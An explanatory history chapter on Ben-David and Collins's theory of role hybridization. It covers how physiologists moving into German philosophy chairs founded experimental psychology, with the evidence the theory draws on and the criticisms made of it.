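# Role hybridization and the founding of experimental psychology

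## German universities and the study of the mind before 1879

Experimental psychology is the study of perception, memory, attention and other mental processes by controlled experiment and measurement. Historians usually date its start to 1879, when Wilhelm Wundt, a professor of philosophy at Leipzig, founded a laboratory for it. Philosophers had written about the mind since antiquity, and well before 1879 physiologists had begun to measure how people see, hear and feel, but hardly anyone worked as a psychologist. The first sizable group of scholars to do so, and to train students who carried on the work, held posts in German-speaking universities.

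Their success needs explaining, because the ideas behind it were not unique to Germany. René Descartes looked for the bodily workings of the mind in the seventeenth century. In Britain, writers from John Locke and David Hartley to Alexander Bain explained thought by the association of ideas, and Francis Galton later measured human abilities. In France, Théodule Ribot made German research known to French readers, and Alfred Binet ran his own experiments. Few of these people had students who became psychologists.

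The sociologists Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins studied this question in the 1960s. Ben-David, who taught at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had already written on how innovations arise in medicine, and Collins's 1965 master's thesis at Berkeley supplied part of the material. *Social factors in the origins of a new science* (Ben-David and Collins, 1966) begins with a count of the works on experimental and physiological psychology in a large 1905 bibliography. The bibliography covers books, reviews and writings on theory or method but omits most reports of single experiments, so it is a better guide to interest in the subject than to the amount of laboratory work.

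| Years | Germany | France | Britain | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1797–1866 | 50 | 19 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 1867–1876 | 38 | 11 | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| 1877–1886 | 57 | 22 | 17 | 9 | 12 |
| 1887–1896 | 84 | 50 | 13 | 78 | 21 |

Germany has the most titles throughout, but up to 1866 it has 50 to France and Britain's combined 39, which is weak evidence for a German origin. Academic descent is stronger evidence: Ben-David and Collins traced who had studied with whom and found that the early American and British psychologists descended overwhelmingly from German teachers, while the French lines were short and mostly died out.

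Ben-David and Collins argued that an idea lasts only where people can make a career of it, and that in the nineteenth century only the German universities offered such a career in psychology. In what they called role hybridization, young physiologists with poor prospects in their own field took posts in philosophy and brought their laboratory methods with them, creating a new kind of scholar whom students could succeed. The argument depends on how German scholars won their posts and on the state of physiology and philosophy by about 1860.

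### How a scholar reached a chair

German universities were divided into faculties, traditionally theology, law, medicine and philosophy. Physiology belonged to the medical faculty. The philosophical faculty also covered languages, history and, at most universities, mathematics and the natural sciences.

A scholar who wanted to teach needed a second qualification after the doctorate, the Habilitation, which normally required a further piece of research and a trial lecture. If he succeeded, he became a Privatdozent, a lecturer with the right to teach but no salary. In Prussia, the largest German state, the faculty alone decided whom to admit, according to *Present Organisation of the German Universities*, a handbook from the early twentieth century; elsewhere the ministry or even the sovereign made the final decision. A Privatdozent's courses counted for students just as a professor's did,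 and he lived on the fees they paid him, family money or other work. He could spend many years in this position and had no right to promotion.

The Extraordinarius was a professor who ranked above the Privatdozent and below the holder of a chair. *Present Organisation* explains that some drew a fixed salary, either to fill out the teaching in a main subject or to cover a subject that had no chair yet. Others had the title but no stipend. Ministries had once given the unpaid title to encourage a Privatdozent who had done well.

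The post academics sought was the chair, or Ordinariat. Its holder, a full professor, was a salaried state official who also earned fees from private lectures and examinations. As a rule, only full professors could vote on university business. A professor's appointment named a subject, but he could lecture on anything within the scope of his faculty. In Prussia, salaried professors were exempt from the retirement rules that bound other officials, so a chair tended to stay occupied until its holder died, moved or became unfit to teach.

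The handbook's account fits the years after 1900 best. *Zur Geschichte der Habilitation*, a history of the second qualification, warns that historians have often assumed the practices of their own day already existed in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The three ranks in the handbook probably did exist by 1860, because the staff figures that Ben-David and Collins used divide teachers into the same ranks in 1864. Finer rules, such as those on retirement, may have differed.

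When a chair fell vacant, the faculty usually sent the government a ranked list of three candidates. The government then issued a "call" to the man it wanted, who had not applied for the chair and was often teaching elsewhere. *Conflicting virtues of scholarship* (Engberts, 2019) describes how the ministry often chose from the list but was free to ignore it. Each state decided for its own universities, so Dresden chose for Leipzig, Karlsruhe for Heidelberg, and Berlin for all the Prussian ones. Professors at other universities wrote confidential letters about the candidates, and a single frank account of a man's failings could slow his career. Most of this evidence dates from 1882 onwards, when the Prussian official Friedrich Althoff controlled appointments in Berlin for a quarter of a century. Engberts nonetheless treats the joint procedure of faculty and ministry as the older custom, which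 Althoff's critics accused him of sidestepping.

Academics therefore built their careers by moving between universities. Hermann von Helmholtz, a physicist and physiologist, accepted a call to the chair of physiology at Heidelberg in 1858 and left it for Berlin in 1871. Each such move opened a vacancy. Before 1870 the system had nineteen universities, and a subject like physiology typically had one chair at each. A Privatdozent's chance of a chair depended on a professor dying or being called elsewhere, or on a ministry paying for a new chair.

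### Physiology and philosophy around 1860

Physiology, the study of how living bodies work, had long shared its chairs with anatomy. According to Ben-David and Collins, German universities set up fifteen separate chairs of physiology between 1850 and 1864, and one of the high points of research in the field fell between 1850 and 1870. A professor of physiology now often also directed an institute with rooms, instruments and assistants. Helmholtz took over such an institute when he arrived at Heidelberg. Researchers there combined medicine with physics by applying electric current to nerves, recording the contraction of muscles and testing the limits of the eye and ear.

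In Berlin in 1845, Helmholtz belonged to a circle of younger physiologists, with Emil du Bois-Reymond, Ernst Brücke and Carl Ludwig, who pledged to recognize no forces in the organism except the ordinary physical and chemical ones. Applying this programme to the senses soon led them to questions that philosophers regarded as their own.

In 1864 the German universities had 36 full professors, 21 Extraordinarien and 23 Privatdozenten in philosophy, compared with 15, 3 and 9 in physiology. Philosophy was much the larger subject, but its reputation had declined. Before about 1830 the idealist philosophers had claimed to stand above the sciences and to reach by reflection what others could learn only by laborious observation. The rise of chemistry, and then of physiology, badly damaged that claim. Ben-David and Collins write that by the 1860s scientists had stripped philosophy of most of its academic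 standing. They rely partly on G. Stanley Hall, an American psychologist who had studied in Germany with the founders of experimental psychology and was hardly a neutral witness to philosophy's decline. They also cite the philosopher Friedrich Paulsen, who had less reason to exaggerate it. He too recalled a contempt for speculative philosophy that set in after the 1830s and faded only near the end of the century.

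A professor of philosophy lectured on logic, metaphysics, ethics and the history of philosophy, and also on psychology, which had been a part of philosophy since ancient times. Psychology as he taught it required no equipment. It was a theory of the soul and its powers or, increasingly, an account of consciousness, of "inner experience" as opposed to the outer world that the sciences studied.

Psychology faced philosophical objections before any physiologist took it up. In the 1780s, Immanuel Kant argued that it could never become a proper science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt* gives his reasons. Kant held that psychology could not be exact, because mathematics cannot express mental phenomena, or experimental, because an experimenter cannot separate one thought from another and hold it still. He also argued that introspection changes what it observes.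 Someone's sadness, for example, becomes a different state when he sets out to study it.

Johann Friedrich Herbart, a philosopher of the early nineteenth century, tried to meet the mathematical objection head on. He built a mechanics of the mind, with equations for ideas that strengthen or suppress one another, but he built it from first principles and had no measurements to put in. The better reply came from a laboratory. In 1834 the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber reported on how people compare weights. He found that the smallest increase a person can notice is a constant fraction of the weight already in the hand. Where I is the first weight and ΔI the increase that the person just notices,

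ΔI / I = k.

If k were one tenth, someone holding 100 grams would first notice an increase at 110 grams, and someone holding 200 grams would first notice one at 220. Anyone with a set of weights could check this regularity in human judgement. Gustav Fechner, a retired physicist at Leipzig, extended Weber's experiments in the 1850s and made them the basis of what he called psychophysics, a mathematical theory of how sensation depends on the stimulus.

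### Timing a mental act

While Weber and Fechner measured sensations, other physiologists used timing to study thinking. Around 1850 Helmholtz had worked out the speed of the nerve impulse in frogs by subtraction. He stimulated a nerve close to the muscle, then farther away, and took the difference between the delays before the muscle contracted as the time the impulse needed to cover the extra length of nerve. In the 1860s Franciscus Donders, a physiologist at Utrecht in the Netherlands, applied the same reasoning to the mind.

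In a simple reaction, a person rests a finger on a key and presses it as soon as a lamp lights up. If three trials took 190, 200 and 210 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), the average would be 200. That time includes the eye's response, the signal's passage through the nerves and the finger's movement.

The experimenter then sets up two lamps and two keys. A red light calls for the right hand and a green light for the left, and the person does not know which is coming. Now the trials take 280, 290 and 300 milliseconds, an average of 290. This is the choice reaction. Eye, nerves and finger have the same work to do as before, so the experimenter takes their share to be unchanged and lets it cancel out:

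choice reaction − simple reaction = 290 − 200 = 90 milliseconds.

The experimenter takes those 90 milliseconds to be the time the person needed to tell red from green and choose a hand. Donders split this interval with a third task, in which either of two lamps may light but the person presses a key only for red. The person must still recognise the colour but no longer has to choose a hand. If that task takes 240 milliseconds, recognising the colour took 40 (240 − 200) and choosing the hand took 50 (290 − 240). Donders could now measure in milliseconds what happens between seeing and acting, which philosophers had treated as a matter for reflection.

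Ben-David and Collins report that Helmholtz, Donders and other physiologists occasionally remarked that their experimental work was making philosophy superfluous. Philosophers had good grounds to reject this claim, even if they accepted all the physiologists' time measurements.

The subtraction works only if the added task changes nothing else. A person who knows that either lamp may light will probably prepare differently from one who is waiting for a single lamp, perhaps by watching more closely and holding the hands less ready. Suppose that the loss of readiness adds 30 milliseconds. Then recognising and choosing together took 60 milliseconds, and the published figure of 90 is 50 percent too high. Kant's point that thoughts cannot be separated for inspection applies almost word for word. The third task does not help, because its results of 40 and 50 must add up to 90 by arithmetic, whatever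 went on in the person's head. This is a serious difficulty, but an experimenter can work on it by varying the tasks and checking whether the supposed stages keep the same length.

More clocks would not settle the other doubt, which was whether the measured interval was an act of choice. The instrument records only the lighting of a lamp and the pressing of a key. The experimenter describes the interval between them as choosing, and relies on the ordinary understanding of choice, which philosophers claimed to examine. A strict physiologist might say that the 90 milliseconds measure a process in the brain and leave consciousness out altogether. Weber's law had already raised the same problem. Its readers could agree on the ratio and still disagree about whether it described the excitation of nerves, the relation between body and mind, or the way a person compares two sensations. The Stanford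 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these three interpretations as incompatible.

Donders's method had one clear advantage over the older psychology. Subjects only had to press a key and did not have to watch themselves think, so Kant's argument about sadness had much less force against it.

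## What a role hybrid is

Ben-David and Collins class Franciscus Donders with the physiologists, not the founders of experimental psychology, although he used timing experiments to answer a question about the mind and got results in milliseconds. He did this work as a physiologist, and a student who hoped to succeed him had to become a physiologist too. Ben-David and Collins think a new science begins when people can hold a position in it and pass that position on, which a discovery or a book cannot bring about by itself.

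### Why a position matters more than a discovery

In many sciences the number of publications, discoveries or researchers fluctuates for a long time without steady growth, then rises steeply and eventually levels off. Ben-David and Collins reasoned that if ideas simply led to more ideas, the steep rise would begin with the first good one. Since it begins much later, either most early ideas lead nowhere or productive ones go unused until someone takes them up and passes them on. They thought that both happen, but that historians had looked almost entirely at the quality of the ideas. Knowing how an idea fared, a historian tends to assume that a failed one contained some mistake and can easily find hidden merits in a successful one.

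They proposed that the ideas a new discipline needs are usually available for a long time and in several places, and that growth begins where some people see them as a chance for a new intellectual identity and, above all, a new occupation. They compared ideas that nobody pursues full time to souls wandering in limbo without bodies, and ideas that belong to someone's job to genes, which pass reliably from one generation to the next. A book can sit unread for fifty years, but when a professor dies, the university usually looks for a replacement, and younger scholars who hope for the post have a reason to learn its methods years in advance.

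Ben-David and Collins held that a new professional identity can come before the growth in research and cause it. This reverses a common account of specialisation, in which knowledge accumulates until no one can master all of it and scholars then divide it among themselves. The dates for psychology are consistent with their view. The last of the five men they count as its founders qualified as a university lecturer in 1880, and the number of publications rose most steeply after that. But experimental results were accumulating in the same years, so the order of events doesn't establish whether the new identity caused the growth in research or the reverse.

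### Moving from one role to another

Ben-David and Collins do not formally define "role", but they use it to mean a recognised position with its own tasks, standards, training and career, which others can enter after the first holder. In 1860 "physiologist" was a role in this sense, but "person who times mental acts" was not.

Role hybridization starts when someone moves from one role to another, for instance by changing profession or academic field. At least for a time, he faces a conflict, because his new colleagues expect him to work as they do while he still judges himself by his old colleagues' standards. He can end the conflict by adopting the habits of his new field and ceasing to care what his old colleagues think of him. If the old field has higher standing, he may be unwilling to do that. He can then adapt the methods of his old role to the subject matter of his new one, aiming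 to create a new role. *Academic Politics in the History of Science* (1980), a history of the German psychological laboratories, quotes the two sociologists' claim that this step marked experimental psychology's "take-off into sustained growth".

In role hybridization, a person moves from one role to another, transfers methods from the old role to the new one, and creates a position that others can fill. The move itself causes a role conflict. Sociologists had mostly studied role conflicts that did not involve a move, in which a person in a single position faced incompatible demands from the people around him, or a person held two positions at once.

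Idea hybridization combines ideas from different fields in a new way without creating a new position. Ben-David and Collins classify most of psychology's early history this way, including Descartes, the British writers on the association of ideas, and Galton. They also include William James, an American who trained in physiology, taught psychology at Harvard, and eventually went back to calling himself a philosopher.

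### What does not count

A physiologist who wins a chair of philosophy in 1875, closes his laboratory, and lectures on logic and Aristotle for the rest of his life has changed jobs. He has resolved the conflict between the two roles by giving up the old one, and philosophy has gained one more philosopher of the usual kind.

Suppose instead that he keeps his physiology post and studies colour vision with a philosopher. Each man contributes what he already knows and answers to colleagues in his own field. They may do excellent work together, but when one of them leaves, there is no vacancy for a specialist in both subjects.

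Collaboration can nevertheless lead to a new discipline by a slower route. The National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, give the example of biochemistry, where partnerships gradually grew into a separate field. Its practitioners usually trained in one of the parent disciplines. Such a discipline matures when enough people have joined to support societies, journals and departments, and its founders may only then move into what the National Academies call "a new professional identity and culture". Role hybridization is one way a discipline can begin, but biochemistry, where the shared work came before the new identity, counts against any claim that it is the only way.

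An amateur with two interests is a different case again. Galton worked on geography, chemistry, photography and statistics as well as on human abilities. He could do so without strain because no colleagues required him to keep to one field, and he did not need to turn his interest in the mind into a position. Ben-David and Collins describe him and the French researchers as adding one more side to the old role of the broadly educated intellectual.

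The line between borrowing a technique and creating a hybrid role is harder to draw. A philosopher who explains Weber's law in his lectures has only borrowed a result, but one who starts running experiments and expects his students to run them has begun to change what a philosopher does, even though he has never left philosophy. Of the five founders, only Wundt had moved from physiology. The other four were philosophers who took up empirical methods. Ben-David and Collins say these four went over to the enemy rather than accept the decay of their own subject, but still count them as creators of hybrid roles.

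Strictly applied, the definition does not fit these four, because they did not change fields. Kusch's *Psychologism* (1995), a sociological study of German philosophy in this period, keeps the term but loosens it. Under his version, the first experimental psychologists qualify if they worked as philosophers in a way that weakened the boundary with natural science, or merely argued that philosophers should work like that. Franz Brentano was an Aristotle scholar who pressed the Austrian government for a psychological laboratory but ran no psychological experiments himself. Kusch calls him "a role hybrid of a rather different kind" from Wundt. The looser version fits more of the founders, but if advocacy is enough, many philosophers who wrote admiringly about science also become role hybrids.

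### Forerunners, founders and followers

To find out who the first psychologists were, Ben-David and Collins took names from five histories of psychology, one each by German, French and British writers and two by Americans. They kept only people who had done empirical work on psychological questions, not just proposed experiments; who had no other settled scientific identity, such as physiologist or psychiatrist; and who belonged to an active group. This left 32 names for the German-speaking universities, 37 for the United States, ten for France and nine for Britain.

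They then sorted people by who had taught whom. A forerunner had no students who became psychologists. A founder had such students but had not himself been the student of a psychologist. A follower had been a founder's student or assistant. They chose this test because historians can check it, and accepted that it may understate influence. Besides Wundt and Brentano, the founders were Carl Stumpf, G. E. Müller and Hermann Ebbinghaus.

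The requirement about identity excludes the Russian physiologists Ivan Sechenov, Ivan Pavlov and Vladimir Bekhterev, whose work on reflexes now appears in histories of psychology. Ben-David and Collins argue that this work entered psychology only because people in other countries had already created the discipline.

The student test does not always agree with the definition of a role hybrid. James taught Mary Calkins and Edward Thorndike, who both became prominent psychologists, so by the test he was a founder. Ben-David and Collins nevertheless treat him as a case of idea hybridization, because he ultimately chose the philosopher's role. The test also counts students, whereas the definition requires a position that others can fill, and someone may train many students for whom no position exists. *Academic Politics in the History of Science* reports that Wundt had had seventeen assistants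 by 1909. Five ended up teaching at Leipzig and four abroad, and only three obtained permanent posts at other German-speaking universities. The rest apparently left psychology. Wundt's school was flourishing by the student test, but these results are much weaker evidence of a new career inside Germany.

### Three doubtful cases

Gustav Fechner comes close to meeting the definition. He was a physicist who turned to philosophy and brought measurement with him. After years of writing unsuccessful books against materialism, he took up Weber's experiments around 1850 because he hoped to show by mathematical law that mind and matter are two sides of one whole. Ben-David and Collins say he had every feature of a founder except a school, so they class him as a forerunner.

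Whether Fechner counts as a founder depends partly on what makes a school. Stumpf met him as a young lecturer, Müller corresponded with him, and Ebbinghaus seems to have returned to academic life after coming across Fechner's *Elements of Psychophysics* by chance. Three of the five founders therefore owed him something, but none counts as his follower because none was his student or assistant. A looser test that counted his readers as followers would make him a founder. A better reason for leaving him out is that he did not try to create a position. He wanted to prove a view of the universe, and once he had published his method, he left it to others to build careers on it.

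Hermann von Helmholtz's professional identity rules him out as the founder of experimental psychology, although he otherwise seems a much stronger candidate. He did more than almost anyone to bring the study of the senses into the laboratory, and Wundt, who became a psychologist, was his assistant at Heidelberg from 1858 to 1864, according to Kusch. If the student test stood alone, Helmholtz would be the founder and Wundt his follower. But Helmholtz studied perception as a physiologist, and when he moved to Berlin in 1871, he became a professor of physics and worked as physicists did, so he changed roles without creating a hybrid.

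There are signs that he sympathized with the new subject. *Academic Politics in the History of Science* notes that in 1890 he and several physiologists lent their names to the masthead of a new journal for the psychology and physiology of the sense organs. But Ben-David and Collins think he apparently saw Wundt's move to philosophy as a betrayal, and he never made such a move.

Hermann Lotze is the hardest case to classify. He trained in both medicine and philosophy, wrote a book on medical psychology, and held the chair of philosophy at Göttingen from 1844, where he lectured on psychology for decades. Ben-David and Collins exclude him, along with Locke and Herbart, as a speculative philosopher who recommended empirical methods without using them. They also list him as an example of idea hybridization.

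It is doubtful that Lotze ever moved between roles, because he was qualified in both fields from the start of his career. It is also doubtful that he transferred methods, because he brought a doctor's knowledge of nerves and muscles into philosophy but not the practice of experiment. Stumpf and Müller both studied under him and became psychologists, so he is not a forerunner by the student test. Only the requirement of empirical work keeps him from being counted as a psychologist. If he were counted as one, Stumpf and Müller would be followers, and only three of the five founders would remain on the list.

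### Does the idea explain success by success?

If historians can recognise a founder only by his followers, they risk arguing in a circle. The argument is that psychology took hold in Germany because role hybrids founded it there, but the evidence that these men were the founders is that psychology took hold among their students. Ben-David and Collins judge partly by outcome when they exclude Karl Groos, a German psychologist who qualified as a lecturer in 1889, from the founders because he came late and had no followers. They criticise historians who find hidden merits in every successful idea, but the same criticism could then apply to their own treatment of successful people.

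The best answer is that Ben-David and Collins use followers only to locate the event, not to explain it. They trace the hybrid role to the supply of posts and the relative standing of physiology and philosophy, and a historian can establish both without knowing who had students. They then compare Germany with France, Britain and the United States, where they find these conditions weak or missing, and no lasting school of home-grown experimental psychologists. Evidence could have contradicted them at several points, for example by showing that philosophy chairs were as hard to win as physiology chairs. Kusch reports that two historians have argued that competition in German philosophy was stiffer than Ben-David and Collins supposed, an objection that could not be made to an empty definition.

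Some evidence for a hybrid role also does not depend on whether the role succeeded. A historian can ask whether a man in a philosophy chair sought a laboratory, taught experimentation and described this as the proper work of a philosopher. Kusch finds that both defenders and opponents of experimental psychology at the time made much of such men's mixed character. Intentions are harder to document. Ben-David, in a later book, described the psychologists as wanting to revolutionise philosophy, but *Academic Politics in the History of Science* points out that he offered no evidence for this.

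This answer defends the explanation better than the choice of sample. Ben-David and Collins hoped their conditions would eventually support a theory that could predict new disciplines, but they chose those conditions knowing that Germany had succeeded. They also took their names from histories of psychology, which mostly record people whom later psychologists remembered, and defended this by arguing that a movement needs well-known figures. A fairer test would include anyone who left physiology for a philosophy post, tried to bring experiments with him and failed to keep a single student. He would have been a role hybrid in everything but the result, and a history of psychology is unlikely to mention him.

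## Ben-David and Collins's argument, step by step

A physiologist who became a role hybrid needed a reason to leave physiology and a reason to keep experimenting afterward. Ben-David and Collins gave a separate social cause for each and used the two together to explain, in five steps, why experimental psychology began in Germany.

1. By the middle of the nineteenth century, scholars in several countries had the ideas that an experimental psychology needed.
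2. Work on those ideas grew continuously only where there was a new role that students could enter.
3. The role arose where three conditions held at once. Philosophy and physiology both offered regular academic posts. Posts were easier to win in philosophy than in physiology (the competition condition). Physiology had higher standing than philosophy (the status condition).
4. In the 1860s and 1870s all three conditions held in the German universities, and nowhere else.
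5. Social conditions, and not ideas alone, therefore explain why experimental psychology began when and where it did.

Ben-David and Collins argue by elimination. If British, French and German writers all had the ideas, the ideas cannot explain why only the Germans founded a lasting school, and the cause must be something that Germany had and the others lacked. Ideas were still necessary, since nobody could have brought measurement into philosophy before Weber had measured the perception of weight.

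The claim about ideas is safest in a weaker form, that they were available in several countries but more accessible in Germany. The techniques for measuring sensation came largely from Weber, Fechner and Helmholtz, who all worked in Germany. A scholar in Paris or London could have taken up their published results, but reading about a reaction-time experiment is a poor substitute for learning to run one, and a young man in Heidelberg could learn from Helmholtz himself.

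### What each condition does

Without regular academic posts, the other two conditions have nothing to act on, since a gentleman scholar like Galton competes for no vacancies.

The competition condition explains why someone moves. A young physiologist compares his chance of a chair in physiology with his chance of one in philosophy. The total number of chairs matters less to him than how often one falls vacant and how many rivals he would have for it. If his odds are better in philosophy, he has a reason to move there, but the odds don't determine what he will do once he arrives.

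The status condition explains why a physiologist who moves into philosophy keeps his methods. Physiologists' approval counts for more in the wider university than philosophers' approval, so when his two roles conflict, he follows the physiologists' standards.

The two conditions can combine in four ways, and the theory has a different prediction for each.

| Posts easier to win in philosophy? | Physiology of higher standing? | Predicted result |
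|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Physiologists move and keep experimenting, and a hybrid role arises |
| Yes | No | Physiologists move and become ordinary philosophers |
| No | Yes | Physiologists stay and study the senses as physiologists |
| No | No | Physiologists stay, and some philosophers may move into physiology |

The case where posts are easier to get in philosophy but physiology does not have higher status is easiest to picture in the 1820s, when idealist philosophers still looked down on laboratory work. A physiologist who won a philosophy chair then would have gained prestige by lecturing in the idealist manner and lost it by dissecting frogs. He would probably have stopped experimenting and would not be remembered as a psychologist.

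Where physiology has higher status than philosophy and also offers good career prospects, physiologists have no reason to leave it. They may still measure reaction times and publish on colour vision, and philosophers may read their results. This produces much idea hybridization, but the study of perception remains a branch of physiology.

When neither condition holds and the two fields are level, nobody has much reason to do anything new. If instead posts are easier to get in physiology and philosophy has the higher standing, the same reasoning implies that philosophers should take posts in physiology and bring their speculative methods with them. That might also produce a new role, but its holders would not be experimental psychologists.

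These combinations also imply when hybridization should occur. Physiology's reputation was already high in the 1850s, but ministries were then founding chairs in it, so a capable young physiologist had good reason to stay. Once most universities had a chair and the founding slowed, his prospects worsened while his field's reputation remained high. Hybrids should therefore appear some years after the expansion of physiology, not at its height. Wundt's first chair of philosophy, at Zurich in 1874, fits this timing, though a single appointment cannot confirm the prediction.

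The two conditions also conflict. A physiologist who enters a less respected field gives up some standing for a better chance of a chair. The lower philosophy's standing, the more he wants to keep his scientific methods, but the less he wants the post. The theory therefore needs a gap in standing large enough that he keeps his methods but small enough that he still wants a philosophy chair. Ben-David and Collins did not measure the gap. Their case is helped by the fact that even when philosophy's standing was low, a professor of philosophy was still a salaried full professor with a vote in the faculty.

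The four founders who started out as philosophers had no physiology career to abandon, so the competition condition cannot explain what they did. The status condition can be extended to them, since a philosopher who took up experiments gained some of the prestige of the natural sciences. But he would then be imitating a more prestigious field, and his motive would be the same whether physiology had many vacancies or none. *Academic Politics in the History of Science* calls it "most doubtful" that the explanation applies to anyone but Wundt.

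### The evidence in the 1966 article

Ben-David and Collins used four sets of data, and each bears on a different step of the argument.

Their count of titles by country and period supports the claim that the ideas were widely available. The earliest period covers seventy years and averages only about seven titles per decade for Germany and just under three each for France and Britain. In the decade after 1866, output was four or five times as high in all three countries, when no country had a psychological laboratory of the Leipzig kind. The bibliographer, writing in 1905, may have known recent work better than old work, which would exaggerate the rise, but probably to a similar degree in all three countries.

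The same count gives mixed support to the claim that continuous growth requires a new role. Over the three decades up to 1896, Britain's output hardly changed, as one would expect if people were interested in psychology but had no occupation in it. Germany's more than doubled, and American output rose steeply once Americans had returned from Germany and found posts at home. But France's output more than quadrupled, growing faster than Germany's, although Ben-David and Collins held that France had no lasting school. They could answer that the bibliography includes much general writing, which educated Frenchmen could produce without being psychologists. But general writing may inflate the German totals as well, so the count cannot settle the matter.

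Much of Ben-David and Collins's argument therefore rests on their chart of teachers and students, which arranges the German psychologists by the decade of their Habilitation, from the 1850s to the 1900s, and links each student to his teacher. It shows continuity better than a count of books, because a reader can see whether the people entering in one decade had studied with those who entered earlier. The links lead back to several founders, and more lead to Wundt than to any other. By 1913 ten experimental psychologists held chairs of philosophy in Germany, and seven of them were students of Wundt or of his students.

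The lines on the chart represent training, not jobs. Ben-David and Collins also listed thirteen men who took the Habilitation with Wundt, and *Academic Politics in the History of Science* traces where they went. Six ended up teaching at Leipzig or abroad. Another six, including Oswald Külpe and Ernst Dürr, found positions elsewhere in Germany. The thirteenth, Hugo Münsterberg, left a position at Freiburg for Harvard and fits neither group easily. All thirteen found academic work, a much better record than that of Wundt's assistants. But these men had already committed several years to a university career, so the list leaves out anyone who saw poor prospects and gave up sooner. It is good evidence that a student could inherit the new role in Germany, but weaker evidence that the role was easy to enter.

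Ben-David and Collins use a table of university posts to support the competition condition, but at first sight it does the opposite. In 1864 philosophy had about 1.2 Extraordinarien and Privatdozenten for each full professor, while physiology had only 0.8. On these numbers, a young physiologist had better career prospects than a young philosopher.

The competition condition could still hold if vacancies were rarer in physiology. Suppose that a professor keeps his chair for thirty years. If appointments were evenly spaced, the 36 philosophy chairs would produce a little more than one vacancy a year, and the 15 physiology chairs one every two years. But the separate chairs of physiology were recent, and if ministries had given each to a first-time professor from 1850 onwards, the earliest would not retire or die until about 1880. A Privatdozent who qualified in 1860 could be fifty before he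 had a real chance of a chair. Calls from one university to another would not help, since each fills one chair by emptying another. Vacancies would come sooner if some of the new professors were older men who had merely given up the anatomy half of a joint chair. Whether the condition holds thus depends on the professors' ages and on how fast new posts appeared after 1864, which a table of ranks for a single year does not show.

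### The history they were arguing against

In 1966 the standard history of the subject was *A History of Experimental Psychology*, by the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring, in its second edition of 1950. Boring had trained under Edward Titchener, one of Wundt's students, so he belonged to the lineage he described. He presented experimental psychology as the meeting of philosophers' theories of sensation and association with physiologists' experiments on nerves and sense organs. Much of his book traces who influenced whom and which problem led to which experiment.

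Boring used the Zeitgeist, or spirit of the age, to explain why an idea caught on at one time and not another. He meant the climate of opinion that makes some thoughts come easily to people and others hardly at all. Two scientists often make the same discovery independently, which suggests that conditions at the time favored it and that someone else would have made it if they had not. On this view, the founders of psychology matter less as individual geniuses than as people who put into words what their contemporaries were ready to think.

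Ben-David and Collins agreed that genius explains little, but they rejected the idea that intellectual readiness is enough. If the spirit of the age was common to all of Europe, it cannot explain why psychology developed so differently in Germany and Britain. If each country had its own spirit, historians need evidence of it other than whether psychology flourished there. Critics of Boring, including the historian Dorothy Ross in a 1969 article, complained that the spirit of the age explains very little.

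Boring's defenders could point out that the status condition also depends partly on the spirit of the age. Many educated Germans admired physiology and held speculative philosophy in contempt, and Ben-David and Collins documented these opinions partly from memoirs. The advantage of their version is that it ties the opinions to two named subjects and adds the availability of jobs, which historians can check in university records.

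Fierro (2015), tracing the influence of social studies of science on histories of psychology, describes the classic mid-century histories as positivist and centred on individuals. He dates the "new history of psychology" in North America to around 1970, a few years after Ben-David and Collins asked who was paid to work in psychology.

### What could refute it

The most direct test of the competition condition would follow everyone who qualified as a lecturer in physiology or philosophy during a decade such as the 1860s, and compare how many in each field won a chair and how long they waited. If the physiologists did as well as the philosophers, the condition is not met, even if Wundt was unhappy at Heidelberg. Ross, one of the historians who thought competition in philosophy was stronger than the argument assumes, suggested in 1967 that men took up experiments because a specialty gave them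 an advantage over other philosophers. This would have led to much the same laboratories, but for a different reason than the one Ben-David and Collins give.

Habit is a simpler explanation than the status condition. A man who has spent fifteen years learning to run experiments will probably go on running them whatever people think of his new field. To separate the effects of status and habit, a historian needs to look at people who moved into a field of higher standing than the one they left. Status matters if they gave up their old methods, but the status condition adds nothing if they kept them as stubbornly as Wundt did. Helmholtz moved from physiology to physics and took up the physicist's role wholeheartedly, but he is a weak test because he had worked on physics all his life and had few habits to break.

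The claim about roles would be doubtful if research on the mind had kept growing for several generations in a country with no posts for it. The French books count slightly against the claim, but they span only three decades.

Comparing countries can test the argument as a whole only roughly. Three conditions, each present or absent, can combine in eight ways. Germany, France, Britain and the United States can supply at most four of these combinations, so several theories will fit the same cases. If all three conditions held only in Germany, that would suggest that something in the German situation mattered. It would not show whether the status condition contributed, or whether open posts in philosophy would have been enough. Answering those questions requires looking at other pairs of sciences, including pairs where every condition held and no new discipline followed.

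Evidence about motives is harder to use. If letters showed that Wundt moved to philosophy because he cared about philosophical questions, Ben-David and Collins could reply that many people have such interests and only some circumstances turn them into careers. That reply is fair if the theory covers a whole group, but much weaker if it fits only Wundt, because the market for professors and his own motives are then rival explanations of one man's decision. *Academic Politics in the History of Science* refers readers to the historian Kurt Danziger for other factors in that decision.

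### The restatement of 1971

Ben-David took up the German case again in *The Scientist's Role in Society* (1971), a comparative history of how scientific work became a recognised occupation. The book covers science from ancient Greece to the American universities of the twentieth century, and psychology, whose founding the 1966 article had explained, becomes one example among many.

The book defines a role, which the article did not. For Ben-David, a role is a pattern of conduct, feelings and motives that people recognise as a unit with its own function. He added that an activity will outlast the people who began it only if some group in society understands and approves of the role. This adds a condition to the 1966 argument. A German psychologist needed a vacant chair, but also ministers, students and colleagues who accepted running a laboratory as a proper part of the job.

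Ben-David also widened the meaning of competition. In the article, scholars compete for posts, but in the book he gave more weight to universities competing for scholars. Germany had many universities under separate state governments, and a state that wanted a well-known professor might have to offer him an institute or create a chair for his specialty. Competition among scholars pushes people out of a crowded field, whereas competition among universities can enlarge the field or make room for a new one, and so remove the pressure to leave. Both may have been at work in psychology, but competition among scholars would appear in the record as blocked careers, and competition among universities as generous offers.

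Ben-David's book also describes the psychologists' aims differently. In the 1966 paper, the migrant was chiefly protecting his own standing, for which a laboratory and a few students would be enough. In the book, the psychologists set out to revolutionise philosophy and win academic recognition for their approach. Since this meant changing what all philosophers did, they should have expected other philosophers to fight back. *Academic Politics in the History of Science* objects that Ben-David left open whether the psychologists ever won that recognition.

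## Were careers in physiology blocked?

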